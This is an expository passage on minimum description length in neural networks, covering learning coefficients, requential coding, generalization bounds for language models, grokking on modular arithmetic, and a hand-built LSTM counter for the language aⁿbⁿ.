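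Their code gives short descriptions to functions that occupy a large volume of weight space. Let V(ε) be the volume of all weights whose predictions cost at most ε extra bits per example compared with the true probabilities. If Alice and Bob assign each function a probability equal to its share of the total volume, a description of the function takes

log₂(total volume / V(ε)) bits.

Alice still has to choose the tolerance ε. Over n examples, it can lengthen the encoded data by as much as nε bits, or about one bit when ε = 1/n. A tolerance 100 times larger could lengthen the data by as much as 100 bits, but would shorten the model's description only in proportion to the logarithm of 100. A tolerance much smaller than 1/n would lengthen the model's description without noticeably shortening the data.

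A theorem from singular learning theory describes how the volume shrinks as ε approaches zero:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number that affects only a smaller correction. Substituting ε = 1/n shows that the model's description takes

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a constant.

If every direction in weight space matters, the region within the tolerance is an ellipsoid with a width proportional to √ε in each of d directions. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2, and the formula reduces to the classical one. When many weights are redundant, λ is smaller.

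Two weights, each between −1 and 1, are enough to show the difference. If the excess loss is w₁² + w₂², the weights within tolerance form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. If a network instead multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the correct output is always zero, its excess loss is proportional to w₁²w₂². This network computes the right function whenever either weight is zero, so the weights within tolerance form a cross along the two axes. The cross has an area of 4√ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), which gives λ = ½ and m = 2.

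| Excess loss | λ | Bits for the model, n = 1,000 | Bits for the model, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 10.3 | 20.3 |
| w₁²w₂² | ½ | 2.8 | 7.0 |

Both networks have two weights, but with a million examples the second takes about a third as many bits as the first. The λ log n term alone would add 5.0 bits to the second network between the two columns. The actual increase is 4.2 bits because the correction for m = 2 is still noticeable at these sample sizes.

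The local learning coefficient (LLC) of a trained network is the exponent for the volume around its particular setting of the weights. Different solutions to the same task can have different LLCs, and the one with the shortest total description may change as data accumulate. Suppose one solution encodes each example in 0.01 fewer bits than another but has an LLC higher by 100. With n examples, it saves 0.01n bits on the data but needs 100 log₂ n more bits for the model, so its total is shorter only after about 174,000 examples.

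### Rounding and factorizing Pythia

If the LLC measures how precisely the weights have to be specified, it should predict how coarsely one can round them. Suppose we round d weights to a grid with spacing h. The cell around the trained weights has a volume of h^d, and it can fit inside the region of tolerable loss only if h^d is at most V(ε). Urdshals and colleagues conclude that the number of bits needed per weight is about

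(λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

This step is less certain than the theorem, because a rounding cell can be small enough in volume but still have the wrong shape. For example, if the excess loss is w₁² and w₂ has no effect, then λ is ½ and the formula gives ¼ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. But w₁ requires twice that many, and a grid with equal spacing uses as many bits for w₂ as for w₁, even though w₂ requires none. Ordinary rounding can therefore take more bits than the volume suggests.

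They tested the relation on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from training steps 2,000 to 90,000. For each checkpoint, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer evenly spaced values until the loss rose by 0.5 (0.72 bits per token if the loss is in natural-log units). They estimated the LLC separately by taking noisy training steps around the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rose on average.

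Over much of training, the number of values needed rose linearly with the estimated LLC. The linear fits had R² of at least 0.98, but they excluded checkpoints that lay off the line. Later checkpoints had higher LLCs and tolerated less rounding. Other loss tolerances gave similar curves.

The straight line is weaker support for the formula than it seems. The formula predicts that the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, should be linear in the LLC, but the fits use the number of values itself. Over a narrow range, the two relationships are hard to tell apart. The LLC and the number of values needed also both increase during training, and plotting the number of values against the training step gives a similar curve, so anything else that rises steadily during training might fit about as well.

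Other ways of compressing the models gave less regular results:

- When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with higher LLCs mostly tolerated less compression, but for the largest model the relation flattened late in training.
- Random noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected trend. Noise of a fixed size did not do so consistently, probably because the weights themselves change in size during training.
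- After they deleted attention heads at random and retrained for 1,000 steps, the loss curves were too irregular to compare with the LLC.
- A cruder rounding method, with a range wide enough for the largest weight, gave worse straight-line fits.

The LLC estimates are uncertain, and they are only in the hundreds even for models with billions of parameters. If λ were 300, the λ log₂ n term would be about 8,000 bits for 100 million passages, or one kilobyte for a model that knows many thousands of facts. Either the estimates are far too low or the constant the formula omits accounts for nearly all of the description. The paper's settings also imply that an estimate of 100 corresponds to an average rise in loss of 3.3, several times the tolerance used for rounding, so some sampled weights fell outside the region of tolerable loss. Urdshals and colleagues call the values unrealistic for large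 networks and use them only to compare checkpoints of the same model.

The theorem assumes that examples are independent and that some setting of the weights gives exactly the true probabilities, neither of which holds for language. It also describes what happens as n grows while the network stays the same size, but compute-optimal models are trained on only 20 tokens per parameter at any size. Even where the theorem applies, "simple" means only that a function takes up a large volume in one architecture's weight space. A function that a short program can compute may take up very little of that space, so a low LLC is not evidence that training has found the shortest program.

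### Sending only what the model has yet to learn

In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) found a much shorter code by changing the data the network trains on. With a prequential code, Alice has to send the exact training text, including details that don't affect the final model. Another sample of similar text would work as well, so she can instead send whichever suitable sample takes the fewest bits to describe.

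The method uses two networks, a teacher and a student. Alice trains the teacher on real text, and Bob never receives the teacher. Both hold identical copies of the student, which starts out untrained.

1. From a shared random seed, Alice and Bob can generate the same numbered list of candidate batches, all written by the current student.
2. Alice picks a candidate by a rule that makes her choices follow the teacher's probabilities, and sends its number.
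3. Both train their copies of the student on that batch and return to step 1.

The number takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities for a batch. The total is the sum of these divergences over all batches, plus a small overhead per batch.

For example, suppose that the student gives heads a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.9. Alice needs 1 bit per flip to send a particular series of the teacher's flips, but only 0.53 if she can choose any series with the teacher's statistics. Once the student has learned the bias, a particular series still takes 0.47 bits per flip, but a series of Alice's choice takes almost none. When she can choose the series, the bits she sends therefore cover what the student has yet to learn rather than the randomness of the data.

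Qiu and colleagues tested the requential code on models with 100 million parameters, trained on web text or small images. It used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the prequential code, which was longer than the models' weights stored at 32 bits each. For compute-optimal language models, the requential code came to about 1 bit per parameter, so these models hold far less information than they could store if trained on random strings.

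Nobody has sent a model this way. At 1 bit per parameter, a 100-million-parameter model trained on 3,800 batches needs about 26,000 bits per batch, so Alice would search through roughly 2^26,000 candidates for each one. Smaller blocks would shorten the search but lengthen the code. Researchers can still calculate the code's length by drawing each batch directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences, which takes 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. This length is a valid upper bound because the code exists, even if finding it is impractical.

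The number of bits needed to describe a model with a given loss fell as the number of parameters rose about a hundredfold. Averaging the predictions of up to eight networks also shortened the code, even though eight networks have eight times as many weights as one. Larger models learn more from each batch, so they need less guidance from the teacher. Part of their advantage comes from computation, since Bob has to do more of it to decode a larger model. Qiu and colleagues think that a similar amount of computation might shorten the descriptions of small models too.

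The code describes the student, which is a different network from the teacher even when it performs almost as well, so it gives only an approximate copy of a model already trained in the usual way. The code is also probably longer than necessary, because its total length never goes down, even when the student forgets something that Alice used bits to teach it.

### What a short description guarantees

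As with image classifiers, a short description of a language model limits how much worse it can do on new data than on its training data. To apply this to language models, researchers first had to decide what counts as one example. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues treated whole documents as independent examples in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). A model can have hundreds of times more parameters than there are documents, so a useful guarantee required extreme compression. They compressed the models by training only a small number of adjustable values, and obtained the first guarantees that pretrained language models do better than random guessing on new data, for models with up to nearly a billion parameters.

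*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) found that compression this severe made the models produce ungrammatical text. The paper counts tokens instead of documents as data points. Because there are far more tokens, milder compression is enough, and the bounds extend to models with 70 billion parameters.

Finzi and colleagues tightened the token-level bound in 2025. With losses in natural-log units, it is

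expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + S√C + √(2C) + loss added by rounding.

V is the size of the vocabulary, and S reflects how much the loss varies between tokens. C is the model's description length in bits, times 0.693, divided by the number of training tokens. A negligible term accounts for the small probability that the bound fails. With 3 bits per parameter, 20 tokens per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, the terms after the training loss add up to about 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits, per token. If the training loss is 2.9 bits per token, the expected loss is at most 5.5, compared with 15.6 for random guessing.

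The bound was evaluated on compute-optimal Pythia checkpoints with weights rounded to 4 bits, excluding the 12-billion-parameter model because the rounding failed on it. The bound improved with model size only because the training loss, the variation between tokens and the damage from rounding all fell. At a fixed 4 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, C and the bound's largest term stay the same.

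The expected loss in this bound is the average loss if we kept every context in the training text and redrew only the next token, not the loss on new documents. A low value shows that the model has not simply stored which token came next in each context. The bound doesn't cover contexts the model has never seen or the quality of long passages it writes.

Qiu and colleagues applied the same formula to the requential code. For compute-optimal models, this gave a tighter bound than 4-bit weights did, even assuming that rounding did not increase the loss. The number of bits per parameter also fell as the models grew, so C shrank and the bound tightened. Their largest character-level model had 247 million parameters, and its expected loss was at most 0.26 nats (0.38 bits) per character above its training loss. According to the formula, a bound this tight requires a description of less than half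 a bit per parameter.

| Description of the model | Model | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights as usually stored | Any | 16 |
| Prequential regret (an estimate, not a code) | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 19 |
| Prequential regret (an estimate, not a code) | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 7 |
| Rounded weights | Pythia, up to 6.9 billion parameters | 4 |
| Requential code | Character model, 247 million parameters | under 0.5 |

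Repeating the training data weakens the bound. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model on the same 100 million tokens many times, its training loss kept falling but its description grew longer. The bound was best after about one pass and then worsened, as expected if the model had begun to memorize the data.

None of these bounds explains why the descriptions are short. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument starts from the observed shape of the loss curve, and a different curve would have given a different result.

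### Structure and randomness in the data

Once the model's description is separate from the encoded data, its length can be used to estimate how much there was to learn. Finzi and colleagues (2026) define a dataset's epiplexity as the length of the program that gives the shortest two-part code, among programs that run within a fixed computation limit. The rest of the code is information that looks random to any model with that limit.

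Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity for web text, chess games and small images by training models with up to 160 million parameters and measuring requential codelengths. In all three cases, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess. The images had the most information overall but the least epiplexity, since more than 99% of their information was unpredictable detail such as exact pixel values. The researchers also used published scaling laws and the prequential regret to extend the estimates to datasets of a trillion tokens, and text again had the most epiplexity and images the least. The regret typically gives values several times higher than the requential code, so the rankings are more reliable than the amounts.

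These estimates depend on the computation allowed, and for natural data nobody knows how much shorter the description could get with more computation. For a cellular automaton, the short solution is known. The automaton in one experiment is a row of cells, each on or off, and an 8-bit rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. A transformer had to predict the row after many steps. When it predicted the final row directly, its estimated description at first grew longer with more computation, probably because it was learning more of the patterns the rule produces. A version that wrote out the intermediate rows did worse on small compute budgets but better above a certain budget, where the estimated description suddenly became much shorter, probably because the network had learned to apply the rule step by step.

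## Modular arithmetic and delayed generalization

Arithmetic with remainders also has a known short rule. Small networks usually find it, but often only long after they have stored the answers to their training examples. In addition modulo 113, numbers wrap around at 113 as the hours on a clock do at 12, so 100 + 20 equals 7. Researchers train a network on the answers to a random 20% or 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 8 comes after 7.

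In 2022, Power and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on modular arithmetic tasks. The networks reached perfect accuracy on the training examples while doing badly on new ones, but their test accuracy often rose sharply much later. This delayed generalization is called grokking.

### A table and a rule

Under the uniform code, each answer takes log₂ 113, or about 6.82 bits. The answers to 20% of the pairs take about 17,400 bits, the answers to 30% take about 26,100, and the whole table takes about 87,100. A network that stores its training answers one by one needs more bits for each additional training example.

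The rule has the same length however many examples there are. If Alice and Bob have agreed to use Python, Alice can send the nine characters (x+y)%113, which take 72 bits, and Bob can work out every answer. This is shorter than a table of 11 answers. In another language the rule might take a few hundred bits more, still far less than 17,400 bits.

Some solutions fall between memorizing every training pair and learning the general rule. Because x + y equals y + x, a lookup table needs only one entry for both orders. If the training set contains 20% of the pairs, sharing entries this way removes about a tenth of them, and the table then gives the right answer for about a fifth of the unseen pairs.

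### The rule in the weights

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out which rule a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs, with weight decay. It fitted the training examples early on and generalized after about 10,000 passes through them. Its weights carry out addition by rotation:

1. The network turns each number a into a point on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It represents the point by its sine and cosine.
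2. It combines the points for a and b using the identity cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb and the matching identity for sines. The result is the point at the angle w(a+b). A full turn leads back to the same point, so the sum wraps around at 113 automatically.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos w(a+b−c), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.
4. It adds up these scores over several frequencies.

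One frequency would rank the right answer first, but the closest wrong answers would score 0.998 against its 1. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weight on each, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.59, because an answer that is nearly right at one frequency is far off at others. Using several frequencies therefore allows confident predictions with much smaller weights.

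Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly. They also replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines. The sum explained 95% of the variance in the scores, and using it lowered the loss on new pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

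The same rule can handle multiplication. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents modulo 112. Only products with zero need separate treatment.

Once they knew the rule, Nanda and colleagues could follow its development during training. They measured how well the network did with only the five key frequencies, and how well it did without them. Both measures changed gradually, well before test accuracy jumped, so the change in the weights was much less sudden than the change in accuracy. The network first memorized the training answers, then built up the rotation rule alongside them, and finally weight decay removed the stored answers. Test accuracy jumped only in this last phase, which Nanda and colleagues call cleanup.

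### Why weight decay favours the rule

This network has about 226,000 weights. It could hold about 177,000 bits at the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured for labels, nearly seven times as many as its training answers take. It therefore has enough room to keep the table. The training loss also puts little pressure on it to drop the table, since both solutions fit the training examples.

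In most experiments, weight decay provides the missing pressure toward the rule. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) summarizes an influential 2023 explanation by Varma, Shah and colleagues. They treat the table and the rule as two circuits, parts of the network that can coexist and can each produce the answer. Weight decay gradually makes the network rely on the more efficient circuit, which is the one that needs smaller weights to produce confident predictions.

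The amount of data determines which circuit is more efficient. Suppose the table needs squared weights totalling 0.5 for each example it stores, while the rule needs a total of 1,000 for any number of examples. Weight decay then favours the table at 1,000 examples, where the table needs only 500, and the rule at 3,000 examples, where the table needs 1,500. The two totals are equal at 2,000 examples, which is the critical dataset size. Grokking happens above this size because the network learns the table faster, but the rule needs a smaller total squared weight.

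Varma and colleagues used this account to predict two new effects and then observed both. If a network that has grokked continues training on a much smaller dataset, its test accuracy becomes poor again ("ungrokking"). If the dataset is close to the critical size, the network's test accuracy rises late and only to a middling level ("semi-grokking"). These predictions are better evidence for the account than its explanation of a curve that researchers had already seen.

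*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports how the delay changes with weight decay strength, using ten runs per setting on arithmetic modulo 97. The last two columns give the paper's measure of the size of the weights.

| Weight decay | Runs that generalized | Average steps to generalize | Weight size at memorization | Weight size later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,808 | 15,060 |
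| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – | 232 |

If the delay between memorization and generalization is just the time the weights take to shrink, it should be inversely proportional to the weight decay. This is roughly true between 0.1 and 1.0, where a tenfold increase in weight decay shortened the delay about twelvefold. If the same relationship held at 0.01, the network would need more than 100,000 steps to generalize, so the runs with the weakest weight decay may have ended too early. Weight decay of 2.0 or more mostly prevents the network from learning the rule.

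### Compressed size during training

Weight decay limits the size of the weights but doesn't directly limit the number of bits they contain. A weight that can take values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 has about 100 possible values, so it holds up to about 6.6 bits. Halving the range removes about one bit if the steps stay the same, but a network could keep the information by using finer steps. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that, in principle, a single weight could encode an entire corpus in its digits.

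DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, therefore tracked the number of bits needed to write the network down. Much of a weight file is noise left over from the random starting point and from training, which ordinary file compressors cannot shorten. Their method removes detail from the weights as long as the training loss hardly changes:

1. Replace each weight matrix with a low-rank approximation, if that takes fewer numbers.
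2. Round the resulting numbers to a grid.
3. Discard the result if the loss has changed by more than a tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise, compress the numbers with the file compressor bzip2 and record the size of the file.
5. Repeat with other ranks and grids, chosen by an automatic search, and keep the smallest file.

A low-rank matrix is a sum of a few patterns, each the product of one column and one row of numbers. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the matrix that turns 512 hidden units into scores for 113 answers has 57,856 entries. Its rank is only about 10, so it can be written with about 10 × (113 + 512) = 6,250 numbers. This form would need more numbers than the full matrix if the rank were 93 or more.

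The size of the smallest file is an effective description length, and it depends on the tolerance ε. DeMoss and colleagues mostly used ε = 1. If the loss is an average in natural-log units, this allows an extra 1.44 bits per training answer, or about 3,700 bits for 2,554 answers. They also varied ε and fitted curves in which the description length decreases linearly with the logarithm of ε, the same form as in the theory of the local learning coefficient.

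DeMoss and colleagues trained transformers on four operations modulo 113. They used one-layer networks trained on 20% of the input pairs for addition and multiplication, and two-layer networks trained on 30% for subtraction and division. They compared training without regularization, training with weight decay, and training with both weight decay and their own regularizer. Their regularizer penalizes high-rank matrices and adds random noise to the weights at every step, which destroys any information stored in very fine differences in their values.

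Every regularized network grokked, and no unregularized one did. With the paper's own regularizer, compressed size rose while the network memorized, peaked around the time it had fitted the training data, and fell as it generalized. Without regularization, compressed size rose in the same way and stayed high. The compressed-size curves were averages over six random seeds.

Plain bzip2, without the rounding and low-rank steps, showed almost none of this rise and fall. Its files were more than ten times as large as the full method's, and their size stayed nearly constant throughout training, with only slight dips at around step 1,000, when the regularized networks generalized. Rounding alone gave files about twice as large as the full method's. It still revealed the rise and fall with the new regularizer, but not for the weight-decay networks on addition and subtraction. A flat curve may therefore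 mean only that the compressor is poor. Similarly, the compressed size of the unregularized networks stayed high under this method but might not under a better one.

### Other measures that fall

A related measure, effective rank, estimates how many patterns contribute substantially to a matrix. DeMoss and colleagues take the matrix's singular values, which are the strengths of its patterns, scale them to add up to 1, compute the entropy, and take the exponential. A matrix with ten equally strong patterns has an effective rank of 10, and one dominated by a single pattern has an effective rank close to 1. The effective rank of the regularized networks fell as they generalized, while that of the unregularized networks stayed near its maximum. Because the new regularizer directly penalizes effective rank, the networks trained with weight decay alone provide better evidence.

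Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, measure the function a network computes rather than the network's weights. They move in a straight line from one input to another and check whether the output also changes in a straight line. If it does, one linear function covers both inputs. They score every pair of inputs this way and use the scores to estimate the linear mapping number (LMN), the number of separate linear functions the network uses. If the inputs form three equal groups and each group has its own linear function, the LMN is 3.

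Liu and colleagues trained three-layer networks on addition modulo 31, on combining rearrangements of four objects, and on XOR, which compares two five-digit binary numbers digit by digit. On all three tasks, the LMN fell steadily after the network memorized the training examples and before it generalized. The LMN varied almost linearly with the test loss, while the weight norm, the overall size of the weights, did not. But the researchers saw the steady fall after memorization only when they measured from the first hidden layer to the output, because the LMN from the other layers soon levelled off.

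On XOR, the LMN rose again for a while after generalization, with turning points at 15 and 20, so a network that has generalized can still become more complex by this measure. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network first treated the digit pairs (0,1) and (1,0) alike, giving three cases for each of the five digits (15 in total), and then temporarily handled all four cases separately (20 in total).

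They interpret the LMN multiplied by the size of one linear function as the amount of information in the compressed network. By that measure, the XOR network's description is still long. Fifteen linear functions from 100 hidden units to 32 outputs have 48,000 coefficients, while a complete table of the answers takes only 5,120 bits. The LMN can show that a network is becoming simpler, but it doesn't provide a short description of it.

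Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, looked for the same change in a much larger network, a 48-layer transformer with about 1.5 billion parameters, trained on arithmetic modulo 97. They replaced each weight with one of four levels, each covering a quarter of the weights in its layer, so shrinking all the weights by the same factor does not change the result. They then cut the weight matrices into 4 × 4 blocks and estimated the Kolmogorov complexity of each distinct block. The estimates come from running a huge number of tiny programs and recording how often each pattern appears in their output, since patterns that many small programs produce are likely to be simple.

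The total complexity stayed high while the network memorized, then dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. In the same period, the vectors for the 97 numbers formed a ring, and most of their variation concentrated in a few frequencies, as the rotation rule would require. By step 100,000, Zhang, Shen and colleagues could skip the attention heads in the middle third of the layers with almost no effect on accuracy.

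However, the block measure is not a codelength, because Bob could not rebuild the matrices from it. It counts each type of block once and adds only the logarithm of the number of copies, which omits their positions. The procedure also does not require the network to keep a low loss after the rounding to four levels. The measure provides good evidence that the weights become more regular, but its totals cannot be compared with the length of a table or a rule.

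### Does simplification cause generalization?

DeMoss and colleagues suggest that the change in complexity is the central mechanism behind grokking, and that small weights are only one way for a network to be simple. In the older view, the weight norm plays the main role. According to *Omnigrok* (2023), networks generalize when the norm lies in a "Goldilocks zone". A network that starts with large weights can fit its training data outside this zone, and weight decay then slowly moves it into the zone.

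Several experiments contradict the strong form of this view, in which the weights must shrink. According to *Two Speeds of Learning*, Kumar and colleagues observed grokking on modular addition without weight decay, while the weight norm increased. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same for addition and subtraction, but the networks in its plot learn from another network's outputs. Those outputs may favour the rule, so this result is weaker evidence about ordinary training. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) cites Golechha, who found grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews at weight norms outside the expected range.

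These findings seem to conflict with those of Nanda and colleagues and DeMoss and colleagues, whose unregularized networks never generalized. However, the set-ups differ, and a network that has not grokked by the end of a run might grok later. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a statistical model in which the delay can persist without weight decay. In this model, regularization can lengthen or shorten the delay, and it determines whether the network can reach a given level of test performance. This is consistent with both sets of findings, although results from a simple model do not establish what happens in transformers.

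The norm often matters, probably because it affects how much each training step changes the network. A step of a given size changes the function more when the weights are small. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the size of a step relative to the weights the effective learning rate, and finds that this ratio drives grokking, not the norm alone. Raising the effective learning rate during training made networks grok at chosen moments. Networks with a fixed norm generalized quickly and consistently across seeds, while those with a variable norm did so only with strong weight decay. In these experiments, weight decay helped mainly by keeping the network able to change, not by penalizing complexity.

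The timing of compression is just as disputed. If simplification caused generalization, it should come first, and forcing a network to be simpler should speed up grokking. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tested both predictions for matrix rank. Rank fell after grokking, and imposing a low rank did not speed up grokking. The experiments of DeMoss and colleagues cannot establish that simplification causes grokking, because they always combined their regularizer with weight decay, which causes grokking on these tasks by itself.

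Other measures change before grokking. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) also finds that the rank of the number vectors falls only after grokking, but it cites a measure of how well the network's frequencies are coordinated that reaches its final level, on average, about 1,700 steps before grokking. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports that spectral entropy (the logarithm of effective rank) in the network's internal representations falls before generalization, even among networks matched for weight norm. Nanda and colleagues' results help explain the disagreement. The rule forms early and the stored answers disappear late, so a measure that detects the rule will change before one that detects everything else in the weights.

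The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the one DeMoss and colleagues make. Networks that grok become simpler by many measures, but none of these experiments shows that a shorter description causes them to generalize. Low rank, at least, looks more like a consequence of generalization than a cause.

### What remains after grokking

The regularized networks compress to a smaller size than the unregularized ones, but they are not necessarily smaller than a table of their training answers. DeMoss and colleagues calculated the same kind of guarantee that Lotfi and colleagues had obtained for large language models. With 2,554 training examples, the guarantee constrains a network's error only if the network takes fewer than about 7,300 bits. None of the networks was small enough, which DeMoss and colleagues attribute to using large networks and a small dataset.

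The guarantee is a stricter test than compression. A 10,000-bit network would compress the 17,400 bits of training answers if its errors took few enough bits to correct, but it would still have no useful guarantee. The actual networks appear to fail both tests by a wide margin. With the dimensions that DeMoss and colleagues list, a one-layer network has about 226,000 weights, or 7.2 million bits at 32 bits each. General-purpose compressors shorten such files by only about a tenth. DeMoss and colleagues say their own compressed files are 30 to 40 times smaller than those from bzip2, which implies roughly 160,000 to 240,000 bits.

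| Description of addition modulo 113 | Bits |
|---|---|
| Python expression | 72 |
| Longest network with a useful guarantee, 2,554 examples | about 7,300 |
| Training answers, uniform code | 17,400 |
| Whole table, uniform code | 87,100 |
| Network after low-rank approximation, rounding and bzip2 (estimate) | 160,000 to 240,000 |
| Weights as stored | 7.2 million |

By this estimate, the compressed network is 9 to 14 times as long as its training answers and about twice as long as the whole table. Of the methods DeMoss and colleagues compared, their own regularizer gave the smallest total description length, which counts both the network and the bits its predictions leave unexplained. That total was still much longer than a short solution would be.

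Some of this excess must come from the compressor. The first version of *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* states that the researchers did not try to find the tightest bounds, and their method cannot use everything we know about these networks. Low-rank approximation turns the output matrix into ten patterns, but it still lists 113 numbers for each cosine, although the frequency alone determines all of them. Choosing five frequencies out of 56 takes only 22 bits. The method can also use up to 3,900 bits to encode the order of the 512 hidden units, which doesn't affect the output.

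The weighted sum of cosines that Nanda and colleagues fitted is a much shorter description. Besides the 22 bits for the frequencies, Alice needs about 40 bits for five coefficients at 8 bits each, and a line of code for the formula. The total should be under 1,000 bits, compared with 26,100 for the network's training answers. The formula also predicts new answers slightly better than the network does. If we care only about the predictions, the network's effective description length is far below that of a table, and nearly all of the excess comes from describing the weights instead of the function. But we have this short description only because people had already reverse-engineered the network, and no general-purpose compressor would find it.

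Training also causes some of the excess. With the same compressor, networks trained with the new regularizer compressed to a shorter length than those trained with weight decay alone, although both groups generalized. So weight decay left removable information in the weights. The fitted formula also supports this, since the part of the network's scores that it leaves out made the predictions slightly worse.

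The strict definition of Kolmogorov complexity would remove almost all of the excess, but it would also remove the rise and fall. As with the image classifiers, Bob can retrain the network exactly, and here he can generate the training answers from the nine-character rule. He can stop at any step, including one at which the network has only memorized, or switch off the regularization, so all of these networks have short descriptions of nearly the same length. The description length rises and falls under a code that describes the weights directly, without repeating the training.

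A golden network could help to show how much of the excess file length comes from the compressor and how much from training. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* notes that Gromov (2023) calculated exact weights for modular arithmetic without training. If DeMoss and colleagues' method produced a long file for such weights, the excess length would come from the compressor. If the file were short, and a trained network of the same design gave a much longer one, the difference would measure the unnecessary bits that training had left in the weights.

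## Counting: networks beside a known short solution

Researchers have encoded a hand-built network and a trained one with the same code for counting, a simpler task than modular addition, for which nobody has yet done this. In the counting task, the networks learn a formal language, which is a set of strings defined by a rule. The language aⁿbⁿ contains every string made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb.

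A program needs only one counter to handle the whole language. It adds one for each a, subtracts one for each b, and predicts the end of the string when the count returns to zero. As with modular addition, the rule stays the same length however many examples there are, while a list of the string lengths seen in training keeps growing.

In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) generate each string by repeatedly adding another a with probability 0.7 or ending the run of a's with probability 0.3. A network reads the string one symbol at a time and assigns probabilities to the next symbol, which may be a, b or an end marker. Only n, the number of a's, is uncertain. Under the true probabilities, each a in aaabbb takes 0.51 bits and the first b takes 1.74, for a total of 3.28 bits. The remaining b's and the end marker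 take none if the network has counted the a's.

### A hand-built counter

The golden network of Lan and colleagues is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design that carries a few numbers in memory from each symbol to the next. At every step it multiplies each number by a "forget gate" between 0 and 1, then adds a proposed change multiplied by an "input gate". Weiss and colleagues had shown in 2018 how such a network could count. The golden network has three numbers in memory and works as follows:

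1. The proposed change to the third number is +1 for an a and −1 for a b.
2. Biases of 127 hold both gates so close to 1 that nothing leaks, and the third number is always the count of a's minus the count of b's. The start marker sets the other two numbers to 1, and they stay there.
3. An output gate passes on one of the three numbers, depending on the current symbol. After a b, it passes on the third, squashed into the range from 0 to 1. This is zero only if the a's and b's balance.
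4. A final layer converts the result into probabilities. After an a, it gives 0.7 to another a and 0.3 to a b. After a b, it predicts another b if the count is above zero and the end marker if it is zero.

The network got every string from n = 1 to n = 1,500 right, and Lan and colleagues state that one can show it to be correct for any n. (In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the counter would stick at about 16.8 million, where adding one no longer changes the stored number.)

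### Weights as fractions

To compare this network with trained ones, Lan and colleagues write every weight as a fraction. One bit gives the sign, and the numerator and denominator follow. Each whole number starts with as many 1s as it has binary digits, then a 0, then the digits themselves, so that the receiver knows where it ends. The weight 2/5 becomes

1 (plus sign), 11010 (the number 2), 1110101 (the number 5),

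or 13 bits in all. A number with k binary digits takes 2k + 1 bits.

Under this code, a weight of 1 takes 7 bits and a weight of 127 takes 19. The builders chose 127 over 128 because it saves two bits. The code ranks weights quite differently from weight decay. *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, 2025) compares 0.1 with 0.02234. Weight decay penalizes 0.02234 less because it is smaller, but the code takes 57 bits to write it as 1,117/50,000 and only 13 to write 0.1 as 1/10.

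Trained weights are long decimals. Lan and colleagues replaced each one with the nearest fraction whose denominator is at most 1,000, but a weight such as 357/1,000 still takes 41 bits to encode.

### The best of 3,360 runs

Lan and colleagues then trained LSTMs of the same size by gradient descent. They tried all 3,360 combinations of four training-set sizes, five random seeds, seven regularization settings, four dropout rates, two ways of drawing the initial weights and three rules for early stopping, which ends training once the loss on separate validation strings stops improving. They kept the network with the lowest validation loss.

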